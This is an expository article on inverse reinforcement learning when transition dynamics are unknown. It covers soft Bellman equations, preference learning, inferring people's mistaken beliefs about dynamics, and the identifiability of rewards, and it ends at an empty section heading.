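# Learning reward functions and transition models together: value learning when the dynamics are unknown

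## Decision processes and the task of inferring a reward

Value learning means inferring what people want from data about them, such as what they do or which of two outcomes they say is better. In machine learning, the result is usually a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world or actions. The system that infers it (the learner) then acts to score well. When the data are observed behaviour, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). But behaviour depends on more than preference. A driver who brakes early may care a great deal about safety, or may be on a wet road. To infer a preference from the braking, the learner needs information about what braking does on that road. The transition model, also called the dynamics, is the rule that gives the effects of actions.

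The first IRL methods took the transition model as given, and researchers tested them mostly in small artificial worlds whose rules they had written. In most real settings the learner must also estimate the dynamics, and if it is wrong about what actions do, it can misjudge what the person wants.

### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states; a set of actions; a transition model P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'; a reward function r(s,a); a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less; and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Definitions differ slightly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a time horizon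 and let the reward depend on the next state too, while several early papers define rewards on states alone.

The five-by-five grid world in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) illustrates the parts of a decision process. Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* has since rebuilt it in public code. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the episode ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but with 30% probability a move goes in a random direction instead. If that direction is equally likely to be any of the four, choosing "north" from a middle square moves the agent north with probability 0.775 and in each other direction with probability 0.075. With 25 states and four actions, the transition table has 2,500 entries, most of them zero.

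A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The probability of a history is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each action under the policy and each transition under the transition model. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward under a given policy, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy.

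Value learning, which means inferring what someone wants, is a different task from estimating a value function, which ordinary reinforcement learning systems do for rewards they already receive. Suppose the reward in the five-by-five grid is 1 on reaching the goal corner and 0 everywhere else, with a discount of 0.9 and no random moves. The value function under the best policy is still positive in every square, with a value of 0.9 next to the goal and 0.43 in the starting corner, eight moves away. If the random moves are restored, the value of every square except the goal falls, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

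*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out that a reward function and the transition probabilities exactly determine the value function and the best policy, and therefore calls the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) adds that a slight change in transition noise can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the learner can reuse the reward to plan again. This benefit depends on having separated the reward from the dynamics correctly.

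### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy. Stuart Russell proposed the reverse in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell formulated this problem for MDPs. The learner knows the states, actions, transition model and discount, and must infer the reward from either the demonstrator's whole policy or a finite set of observed trajectories.

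Their central result describes every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. The argument is short, and the transition model does nearly all the work in it. Let rewards depend on states only, and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice is action 1 in every state. The reward for being in a state is then the same whatever the demonstrator does next, so it cannot favour one action over another. It follows, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, works out, that action 1 is optimal exactly when it leads to next states of at least as high an expected value as any other action does. Write P₁ and Pₐ for the matrices of transition probabilities under action 1 and under some other action a. The requirement is P₁V ≥ PₐV. The values come from the rewards through V = R + γP₁V, which solves to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substitution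 gives the condition in the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) prints:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The only unknown is R, the list of rewards with one entry per state. Its coefficients come from the transition probabilities and the discount, so changing the transition table generally changes which rewards fit. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, and many others usually do too. Ng and Russell chose among them with a linear program that maximises the margin between the best action and the second best while penalising large rewards.

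Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the demonstrator's performance rather than recover the reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In driving, for example, one feature might record a collision and another the use of the middle lane. A policy's value is then the weighted sum of the expected discounted amounts of each feature it accumulates. If the learner finds a policy whose amounts match the demonstrator's, its value equals the demonstrator's whatever the true weights are. The algorithm alternates between guessing weights under which the demonstrator does better than every policy found so far and computing the best policy for those weights. Abbeel and Ng proved that it stops after a bounded number of rounds with performance close to the demonstrator's, though the final weights may be wrong.

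Ramachandran and Amir still infer the reward, but as a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer. They start from a prior and update it on each observed choice, taking the probability of an action to be proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)), where Q is computed for the candidate reward and α represents confidence in the demonstrator's skill. This allows the demonstrator to make mistakes, because an action that is poor under a candidate reward counts as evidence against that reward without ruling it out.

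*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduces maximum causal entropy IRL, which returns to matching feature counts and removes an ambiguity in it. Usually no optimal policy reproduces an imperfect demonstrator's feature counts, but many randomised policies do. The method chooses the most random of these, measuring the randomness of each action given only what the agent has seen by that point. "Causal" refers to this restriction, which matters when outcomes involve chance. Gleave and Toyer explain that an earlier maximum entropy model, which is sound for deterministic environments, implies risk-seeking behaviour in random ones. It scores whole histories by their reward, so it treats a lucky outcome with a high enough reward as likely, as if the agent could accept a penalty to make that outcome more probable.

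In a simulated test, Ziebart and colleagues trained their method on five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter, each 100 steps long. The controller they derived from the inferred costs did better than the demonstrations on the original cost function. An earlier method looks for costs that make the demonstrations optimal. No such costs existed here, so the controller from that method did poorly. The learner had access to the simulator's dynamics throughout.

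### Soft choice

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that most contemporary IRL has converged on the causal entropy model. Its account of the demonstrator fits in three lines, known as the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with the sum over actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first equation defines the value of an action, Q, as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states with probabilities P(s'|s,a). The second defines the value of a state, V(s), as a "soft" maximum over the Q-values of the actions available there. When one action is far better than the rest, V(s) almost equals its Q. When two actions tie and no others come close, V(s) exceeds their Q by log 2, about 0.69, because the model includes a bonus for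 choosing randomly. The third equation makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q, so better actions are more likely and no action is impossible. If two actions have Q-values of 8.1 and 5.9, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 90% and 10%.

Only differences between Q-values in the same state affect the choice, and the size of the rewards now affects how consistently the demonstrator picks the best action. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the same demonstrator almost perfectly consistent. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood is similar, but it applies the exponential to Q-values computed as though all later choices will be optimal, whereas in the soft equations the agent takes into account that its later choices will be noisy too.

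For a known reward and a discount below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the first two lines repeatedly. This procedure, called soft value iteration, is a form of planning and requires P.

### Where the transition model enters

IRL runs that planning step inside a search. In Gleave and Toyer's version, the learner guesses a set of reward weights and solves the soft equations for them. It then rolls the resulting policy forward through the transition model from the starting distribution to find how much of each feature the policy would accumulate. It compares these totals with the demonstrator's, shifts the weights to shrink the difference, and plans again. Each round uses the transition model twice, first to work out what the demonstrator would choose and then to work out where those choices lead. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm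 and Bayesian IRL also plan inside the search. Bayesian IRL computes a Q-function for each candidate reward, although Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by reusing the previous candidate's policy for as long as it stays optimal.

The dynamics matter even if we look only at the demonstrator's actions. The log probability of a trajectory is the sum of an action term and a transition term. With known dynamics, the transition term is a constant that the search can ignore. But the action term also depends on the transition model, because the policy depends on Q and Q contains E[V(s')].

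The same choices can imply very different rewards depending on the transition model the learner assumes. Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from one of Ziebart's, in which an agent can reach its goal by a safe two-step route or try a one-step shortcut that sometimes lands it in a pit. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is worth 10, the discount is 0.9, only the goal and the pit carry rewards, and the episode ends at either one. The safe route then has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. If the demonstrator takes it nine times in ten, soft choice puts the shortcut's Q-value at about 5.9. The pit must then be worth about −1.5 to the demonstrator if the shortcut fails 30% of the time, or about −24 if it fails 10% of the time. If the learner believes that the shortcut never fails, no value for the pit can explain the behaviour, and the learner has to attribute some other dislike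 to the demonstrator.

Repeatedly solving the MDP also takes a lot of computation. Arora and Doshi note that this step takes up most of the time in each round, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe one. They also list the transition function and the choice of features among the prior knowledge that IRL needs to be correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) likewise concludes that methods that plan repeatedly need an accurate model. It adds that demonstrations alone often cannot supply one, because an expert visits desirable states and takes desirable actions, leaving little record of anything else.

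### Learning a reward from comparisons

Demonstrations are not the only source of data. A person who cannot perform a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks better, and course slides from Stanford recommend such relative judgements on the ground that they are easier to give than scores. The standard way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let A and B be two short stretches of behaviour, and let R(A) and R(B) be the sums of the rewards along each. The model sets the probability that the person prefers A at

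P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

This is soft choice again, but the options are two whole stretches of behaviour instead of single actions. If the rewards sum to 3 in the first stretch and 2 in the second, the person has a 73% chance of preferring the first. If the sums are equal, the chance is 50%. The learner adjusts the reward function, now often a neural network, to make the recorded preferences as probable as it can.

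The formula contains no transition model. The states along A and B are already recorded, so fitting the reward requires no planning, which is an advantage over IRL when the dynamics are unknown. The dynamics still matter before and after the fitting. Something has to produce the behaviour that the person compares, and once the learner has a reward, it must still predict the effects of its actions, or try them out, to pursue it.

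### What a grid world supplies for free

Abbeel and Ng's main test world was a larger grid, 128 squares by 128, in which 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. They divided it into 64 blocks and gave a few randomly chosen blocks a positive reward. They hid these rewards from the learner, which made the problem harder because it had to find the valuable blocks from the demonstrator's movements alone. The learner was given everything else about the world before the first demonstration.

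- The learner had the state description. Each of the 16,384 squares was a state, fully visible, and 64 ready-made features marked exactly the blocks in which rewards could differ. A car's camera delivers pixels, and nobody hands over the list of things in them that a driver cares about.
- It had the set of actions, the same four that the demonstrator chose from.
- It had the transition probabilities, including the 30% failure rate, and used them to compute an exact solution for every guess at the reward.
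- It had the discount factor, 0.99, and so knew how far ahead the demonstrator was looking.
- It had a demonstrator who knew the same rules. The expert's policy was the optimal one for the very MDP that the learner was solving.

Researchers relaxed the last of these assumptions early on, but only in part. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that stopped learning slightly short of the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Both sometimes acted badly, but the learner had the correct transition table for their environment, and the planner used that same table to look ahead. Even assistance games, which treat the person and the machine as partners in one decision problem, usually assume that both know the rules. A human demonstrator has their own beliefs about what actions do, and these may match neither the world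 nor the learner's model of it.

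## The real dynamics, the demonstrator's beliefs and the learner's model

Value learning with unknown dynamics involves three separate transition models, although papers often write P for all of them. The real dynamics produce the outcomes of actions. The believed dynamics are the transition model the demonstrator uses to choose actions. The learner's model is its estimate of the real dynamics, which it uses to plan.

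Herman and colleagues write the real dynamics as P and the dynamics the demonstrator believes in as P_A. In the log probability of a demonstration, the action term depends on the reward and P_A, and only the transition term depends on P. Recorded outcomes are therefore evidence about P, while recorded choices are evidence about the reward and P_A together. Suppose a player presses "left", expecting a ship to go left, but it goes down. A learner that fits a model to many such records will correctly learn that "left" moves the ship down. If it then uses this model to interpret the player's choices, it will wrongly conclude that the player wanted the ship to go down.

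A demonstrator can also be wrong about the present state. Someone who walks to a café that has closed for the day may still know where each street leads. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models this kind of mistake. Each agent plans towards a goal from the state it believes it is in, and an observer infers the goal and the beliefs together from the agent's actions. The model uses the same rule for every agent to describe how actions change the world. Most of this section instead concerns false beliefs about that rule.

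### A shortcut and a bridge

A traveller can take a sure road worth 1 or try a shortcut that reaches a goal G with probability p and otherwise yields 0. Over many trips, the traveller takes each route half the time. Under soft choice, equal frequencies mean equal values, so p × R(G) = 1.

In this equation, p is the traveller's estimate of the probability that the shortcut works. If the traveller thinks it works 80% of the time, R(G) is 1.25. If the traveller thinks it works 30% of the time, R(G) is 3.33. Both values fit the record equally well, but they lead to different predictions when the dynamics change. If a new bridge makes the shortcut certain to work, and the traveller knows it, the probability of taking the shortcut becomes exp R(G) / (exp R(G) + exp 1), which is 56% for R(G) = 1.25 and 91% for R(G) = 3.33.

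Suppose the real success rate before the bridge is 80%, but the traveller believes it is 30%. A learner that has recorded hundreds of attempts correctly estimates the rate at 80%. Using 0.8 in the equation, it infers that G is worth 1.25, when the traveller values it at 3.33. When it plans on the traveller's behalf, it rates the two routes equally, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The shortcut is actually worth 2.67 to the traveller, far more than the road. More data on crossings would not correct the mistake, because it would only make the estimate of 80% more precise.

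An overconfident traveller can lead the learner to take risks. Suppose the shortcut really works 30% of the time and the traveller believes it works 80% of the time. The learner, again using the correct rate, infers a value of 3.33 for a goal that is worth 1.25. If repairs later raise the success rate to 50%, the learner values the shortcut at 1.67 and sends the traveller that way. The shortcut is really worth about 0.63 to the traveller, so the sure road would have been better.

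The learner therefore needs two values of p for the shortcut, the traveller's believed p to interpret the traveller's choices and its own estimate of the real p to plan. It also needs the believed p for planning when its plans depend on what the traveller will do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Helper-AI Design* (Duroselle, 2017) studies a machine and a person who share a reward and act together but hold different transition models. In one example with two states and a discount of 0.9, the person wrongly thinks that the machine's actions make no difference, and so always plays the same way. The pair's expected total reward is 0 from one state and 1 from the other if the machine plans as though the person knew the real rules, but rises to 1.3 and 2.9 if the machine plans around the person's actual beliefs.

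### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

Most IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs are true. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey comparing IRL with economists' methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, describes it as a strong identifying assumption. The assumption lets a researcher estimate the transition probabilities from recorded outcomes and treat them as the agent's beliefs. It is most doubtful for inexperienced people. *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models* gives the example of rafting down a fast river. Someone with little experience of rafts and an uncertain idea of the riverbed has an inaccurate model of the river, and a researcher who assumes a perfect model may misinterpret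 the rafter's actions.

The shortcut equation can also be solved for the traveller's belief when the reward is known. If the learner already knows that G is worth 2, then a traveller who takes each route half the time must believe that the shortcut works 50% of the time. In a recent example cited by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of their serve affects their chance of winning the game. The state was the score within the game and the action was the direction of the serve. They fixed the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which was reasonable, and also restricted the form that the beliefs could take.

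Education researchers had used the same idea to find out what students misunderstand. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, start with a set of transition models a student might believe and a prior probability for each. For each model, they compute the Q-values of a student who believes it and wants to reach the known goal. Soft choice turns these Q-values into the probability of the student's recorded actions, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability that the student believes that model.

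In a test of the method, 25 people learned to steer a spaceship with unfamiliar buttons. Each button either usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it in a random direction. In some phases the participants tried out buttons and watched the results. In six others they planned a flight by entering a whole series of presses to take the ship from one place to another. They could also use on-screen menus to state what they thought each button did. The belief that the model rated most probable matched the participant's stated belief in 73% of the flight plans. When the presses were ambiguous enough to puzzle a human observer too, the model tended to spread its probability over all the beliefs that fitted them.

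This experiment is valuable because the participants' stated beliefs provide a check on the inference that is independent of their actions. A second study had no such check. In a game about cell biology, 127 students bought mitochondria and chloroplasts to help a microbe survive, and Rafferty and colleagues inferred how many of each a student thought best. The inferred numbers predicted scores on a later test of the material, and ability was highest among students whose inferred numbers were moderate for both. That is consistent with the game's rules, since the microbe needs both but an excess wastes resources. It is weaker evidence than stated beliefs would be that the students held the beliefs the model assigned. The same researchers reported two laboratory experiments in *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), where the model recovered people's beliefs in a simple environment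 about as accurately as human observers did. They also used the model to give learners feedback in real time.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

A list of candidate beliefs becomes impractical when the possible misconceptions are numerous or vary continuously. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) replaces the list with an adjustable model of the dynamics the person believes in. The model is fitted to the person's actions on tasks whose rewards are known, and is then used to infer what the person wants in new tasks. The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed during the demonstrations, and that the learner knows the real dynamics or has learned them separately.

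Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, uses the soft Bellman equations with the usual roles exchanged, so that the reward is given and the transition model is unknown. Let T be the believed dynamics, which are the same in every task, and let Rᵢ be the known reward in task i. Each task has its own Q-function, Qᵢ, because its reward is different. If Qᵢ really comes from planning with T, then the following quantity, the soft Bellman error, is zero for every state and action:

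δᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − E[Rᵢ(s,a,s') + γVᵢ(s')], where T gives the probabilities of s'

The learner searches for the T and the Q-functions that minimise

−Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s,a)²

The first sum runs over the demonstrated actions and becomes smaller as the Q-functions make those actions more probable. The second runs over states and actions and penalises Q-functions that planning with T would not produce. The constant ρ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula leaves out the real outcomes of the person's actions because they may not be what the person expected.

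When states are continuous, the learner makes two approximations. It cannot check the Bellman error at every state, so it checks the error at a sample of states that it reaches by acting at random in the real environment. It also uses a deterministic T, which gives a single next state, so it does not have to average over next states.

With only one task, the method can infer an absurd model of the demonstrator's beliefs. Suppose every demonstration is an attempt to reach the same corner of a grid. A belief that any button leads to that corner from any square would explain the attempts. Demonstrations on several tasks rule this out, because a single T must then explain attempts to reach many different targets.

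Reddy and colleagues also propose a restriction on T that they call the action intent prior. They assume that a person who presses a button expects the effect that some button really has:

T(s'|s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,b) f(b|s,a), with the sum over buttons b

Here P is the real transition model, and f(b|s,a) is the probability that a person who presses a in state s intends the effect of b. This exactly describes someone who has confused "left" and "down", but it cannot describe someone who thinks that a button moves two squares when no button does.

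Even then, more than one belief may fit the data equally well. Duroselle, whose setting also has a known reward, found empirically that some believed models lead to exactly the same behaviour in every situation. He suggests grouping models that produce the same behaviour and predicting from the group instead of estimating the belief itself.

### From believed dynamics to rewards

Reddy and colleagues first tested their method on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid, where any square could be the target. One user confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while another confused them differently in different squares. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. It estimated the users' beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and the consistently confused user's beliefs were much easier to estimate. The action intent prior helped with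 that user and had mixed effects with the other.

Reddy and colleagues then used the consistently confused user to test reward learning. One learner ran maximum causal entropy IRL on the usual assumption that the user knew the real dynamics. A second ran the same algorithm with the believed dynamics that inverse soft Q-learning had recovered. They scored each learned reward by how much true reward a policy trained on it collected. The first learner failed, because a user who presses the wrong buttons appears to be heading for the wrong places. The second found accurate rewards. A third learner, which used a variant of the SERD algorithm to estimate the reward and the believed dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than the second. Reddy and colleagues connect this difficulty to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that preferences cannot be separated from irrationality using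 behaviour alone.

The comparison shows how much harm a wrong assumption about beliefs can do, but the test favors the method in two ways. The simulated users planned almost perfectly inside a false model, as the method assumes, and the learner already had data on how they pursued known goals. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm can in principle work when the rewards are unknown, but that finding the right beliefs is then usually too difficult.

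Another simulation modeled people's tendency to ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict how objects move. The simulated user steered a point toward a target as though each key set its velocity, but the keys actually changed its acceleration. The point swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The learner correctly inferred from these failures that the user believed that inertia did not exist and that the keys controlled velocity.

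### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards. Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The learner had no equations for the game but could run it with different settings, so it drew 100 random combinations of settings and represented the players' beliefs as a probability distribution over them.

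Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The participants played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, which would make the forces weaker and the craft slower to fall, and they often crashed in the real game.

The learner used this estimate to help the participants. When a participant pressed a key, the learner computed where the craft would have gone next in the slower game and assumed the participant wanted it to go there. It then chose the action that would bring the real craft closest to that state, without being told where the participant was trying to land.

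Each participant played 45 episodes with this help and 45 without it, in an order that varied so that practice would not favour either condition. With help, participants had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. They also switched between controls much faster, averaging 84 actions a minute with help and 18 without, which allowed them to steady the craft. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" was 5.25 with help and 2.75 without.

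Reddy and colleagues assisted each participant using a model fitted to the unassisted play of earlier participants. Afterwards they fitted a model to each participant's own unassisted play and found the same result. The players therefore shared whatever the method had detected, but this agreement cannot establish that it was a belief.

All of these estimates use simple models of the dynamics. Reddy and colleagues report that the believed models in their continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and they say that larger models would need better ways of ruling out false solutions than several tasks and the action intent prior. Describing a person's beliefs about traffic, illness or other people would take far more than seven parameters.

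### Inferring rewards and beliefs together

Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, aims to infer an animal's reward and beliefs from the same behaviour. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues describe the animals they want to study as "rational but not optimal" in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), meaning that an animal chooses the actions that would earn the most reward if its picture of the world were right. In their notation, φ denotes the parameters of the real world and θ denotes the parameters of the animal's internal model, which cover its subjective reward, the dynamics it assumes and the noise in its senses. The experimenter knows φ and tries to estimate θ.

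The animal in this setting cannot see the full state, so it can be wrong about the state as well as the dynamics. It combines noisy observations with its internal model to keep a running estimate of the state, and acts on that estimate. The experimenter sees the true state and the actions, but not the animal's observations or estimates.

Kwon and colleagues train one neural network controller on the whole family of problems, with θ as an extra input, to avoid solving a new planning problem for each θ. The trained network can produce the behaviour of an animal with any θ in the family. The method then starts with a guess at θ, draws samples of what the animal might have observed, changes θ to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeats.

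Their test task is based on experiments in which an animal moves through a virtual landscape towards a "firefly" that blinks once and disappears. The ground shows how fast the animal is moving but has no landmarks, so the animal has to work out its position from its own movement. It gets a reward if it stops close enough to the target. With 500 trials of roughly 5 to 15 steps each, the method recovered parameters close to the true ones.

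The subject in this test was another simulated agent that obeyed the theory, so the result shows that the calculation works if the theory is true, but not whether animals or people behave that way. The method also depends on having the right family of models, because the experimenter specifies the physical form of the task and the reward, and estimates only the parameters from the data. That is reasonable for a laboratory task that the experimenter built, but much harder for ordinary human behaviour.

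### False beliefs or poor planning

All these methods attribute mistakes to a wrong model and assume that people plan well within it, apart from some random variation. But people may often have the right model and plan badly. Reddy and colleagues contrast their approach with work that attributes poor choices to particular planning biases, including *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016).

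Suppose two travellers in the shortcut example both value G at 3.33, and the shortcut really works 80% of the time. One believes that it works 30% of the time. The other knows the true figure but ignores it and picks a route at random. Both take the shortcut on half of their trips. If someone tells them the true figure, soft choice predicts that the misinformed traveller will take the shortcut 84% of the time, while the careless one will continue at 50%. After the bridge opens, the figures are 91% and 50%. Correcting a person's information, or changing the dynamics in a way the person knows about, can therefore distinguish the two explanations when a record of ordinary choices cannot.

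The Lunar Lander study included no such test, and its main finding has another plausible explanation. The participants may have known how fast the craft would fall but been unable to react in time. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help a player with slow reactions whatever they believed. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, not with another way of slowing the craft. The improvement is good evidence that the fitted model can help people, but much weaker evidence that it describes their beliefs.

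The best evidence that real subjects act on a wrong model comes from *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013). They studied a monkey that controlled a device through a brain-machine interface, which translates recorded brain activity into movement. They found that the monkey's internal model differed from the true dynamics and explained its neural commands significantly better than the true dynamics did.

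Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, examined the rival explanations in more detail. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to targets on a screen by means of activity in tens of neurons. The researchers had written the rule that turned the activity into movement:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ + b

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, u is the neural activity, and A, B and b are fixed numbers. The real dynamics were therefore known exactly. To find the monkey's version of A, B and b, Golub and colleagues assumed that the monkey always aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. The monkeys had to estimate the cursor's position because visual information took 100 to 133 milliseconds to affect their neural activity. Their commands pointed most accurately at the target when measured from the cursor's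 current position, which they could not yet have seen.

The monkeys succeeded on nearly 100% of trials, usually in under a second, but they still made errors in cursor movement. The mismatch between their fitted internal models and the real rule explained about 65% of these errors, 70% for one monkey and 59% for the other. The researchers estimated these percentages on trials they had not used to fit the models.

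Golub and colleagues considered whether the monkeys had lost interest, could not produce the necessary activity, or were subject to noise. On trials where the cursor wandered, the neural activity still pointed straight at the target when the researchers interpreted it through the internal model, which suggests that the monkeys were trying. The monkeys could also readily move the cursor in every direction. To test for noise, the researchers simulated monkeys with accurate internal models and added noise like that in the recordings. In the simulation, the errors were larger under the fitted models than under the real rule, the opposite of the result in the real data.

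This is strong evidence against those three alternatives, but it does less to rule out poor planning. Moving a cursor straight to a visible target requires hardly any planning, so the monkeys had little opportunity to plan badly. When Golub and colleagues fitted the internal models to the cursor's movements alone, without the neural recordings, the models no longer explained the errors. The researchers suggest that they might not have found the mismatch from behaviour alone. This is a problem for value learning, where behaviour is usually the only data available.

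One approach is to include all the possible explanations in a single model. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* does this for people who follow a moving target with a mouse. It estimates how uncertain a person is about the positions of the target and the cursor, how costly the person finds movement, how variable the person's actions are, and how the person's internal model differs from the true one. Behaviour is then attributed to a false belief only where noise and effort do not explain it. *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions* shows how much these other factors can explain. It treats the way people cross open ground, with and without landmarks, as good control under uncertainty in perception, memory and movement, combined with personal costs such as effort.

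Reddy and colleagues raise another possibility, between false belief and poor planning. People may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because planning with the real ones is too demanding. Their behaviour would then look just like that of someone with a false belief, and inverse soft Q-learning would recover the simple model in either case. The distinction makes no difference to interpreting choices in the same task. It does matter if the learner is meant to help by providing information, since people who already know the real dynamics gain nothing from being told about them. It also matters when circumstances change. Someone who simplifies under time pressure may use a better model when there is more time, and a learner that treats the simpler model as a fixed belief would then infer the wrong reward.

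## What behaviour can reveal about rewards and dynamics

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it. If a reward is not identifiable, more demonstrations of the same kind make the learner more certain of the demonstrator's policy but do not narrow the set of rewards that fit that policy. Ng and Russell's inequality describes this set for a demonstrator who always acts optimally. For a demonstrator who follows soft choice, an equation describes it, because the frequency of each action shows how much better that action is than the alternatives.

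### The rewards that fit one policy

Suppose the learner knows the transition model and the discount, and has watched for so long that it knows the policy π exactly. Taking the logarithm of the third soft Bellman equation and substituting the first gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The learner knows π but not the value function V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the policy puts no constraint on V at all. Choose any function v of the state, and the reward

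r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

produces exactly the policy π and has v as its value function.

We can check this by substituting v for V in the soft equations. In the first equation the γE[v(s')] terms cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). The second equation then gives V(s) = v(s), because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. So v solves the equations and is their only solution. The third equation then gives π.

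In a five-by-five grid with four actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers, one for each state and action. The policy gives only 75 independent numbers, since the fourth probability in each state follows from the other three. The missing 25 are the values v(s), which the learner can set freely.

A person stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to the kitchen, the right door leads to the garden, and the visit ends in either place. The person takes the left door 73% of the time, so its Q-value is higher by 1. With a discount of 0.9, one explanation is that the person values the kitchen 1.11 more than the garden. Another is that the person is indifferent between the two places and likes using the left door. Both rewards belong to the family above. If a builder switches the doors' destinations and tells the person, the share of left-door choices falls to 27% under the first reward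 and stays at 73% under the second.

Economists faced the same problem in models of sequential choice. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choices determine payoffs once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. If the reference action's reward is 0 in every state, the formula above becomes 0 = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] for that action. This gives one equation per state, so there are as many equations as unknown values v(s).

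But the zero is an assumption. Suppose a researcher studying the hall gives a reward of 0 to using the right door and to staying in either destination. The kitchen and the garden must then be worth the same, so any preference between the doors must come from the reward for using the left door. This reward function fits the existing choices perfectly, but if the person cares about the destination, it gives the wrong prediction for the switched doors.

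### Potential-based shaping

Any two rewards in the family differ by a term of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state called a potential. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that adding rewards of this form, for any Φ, keeps the optimal policies the same in every environment. Over a long run the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no action can change. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is sure to preserve the optimal policies unless the designer knows more about the decision process. Course notes titled *Reward Shaping* credit a similar result to Porteus in 1975, who also described changes to the dynamics that leave the best policy unchanged.

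Setting Φ = −v turns shaping into the ambiguity of IRL, except that a shaping bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts when the dynamics change. The reward r(s,a) instead contains an average over next states, which the learner computed under the old dynamics and then fixed. This average no longer cancels under new dynamics, so the two explanations of the left door agree only until the builder arrives and changes the dynamics.

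*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies. It uses the result to explain why ambiguity shrinks when a learner combines several data sources or tasks.

### When the demonstrator's beliefs are also unknown

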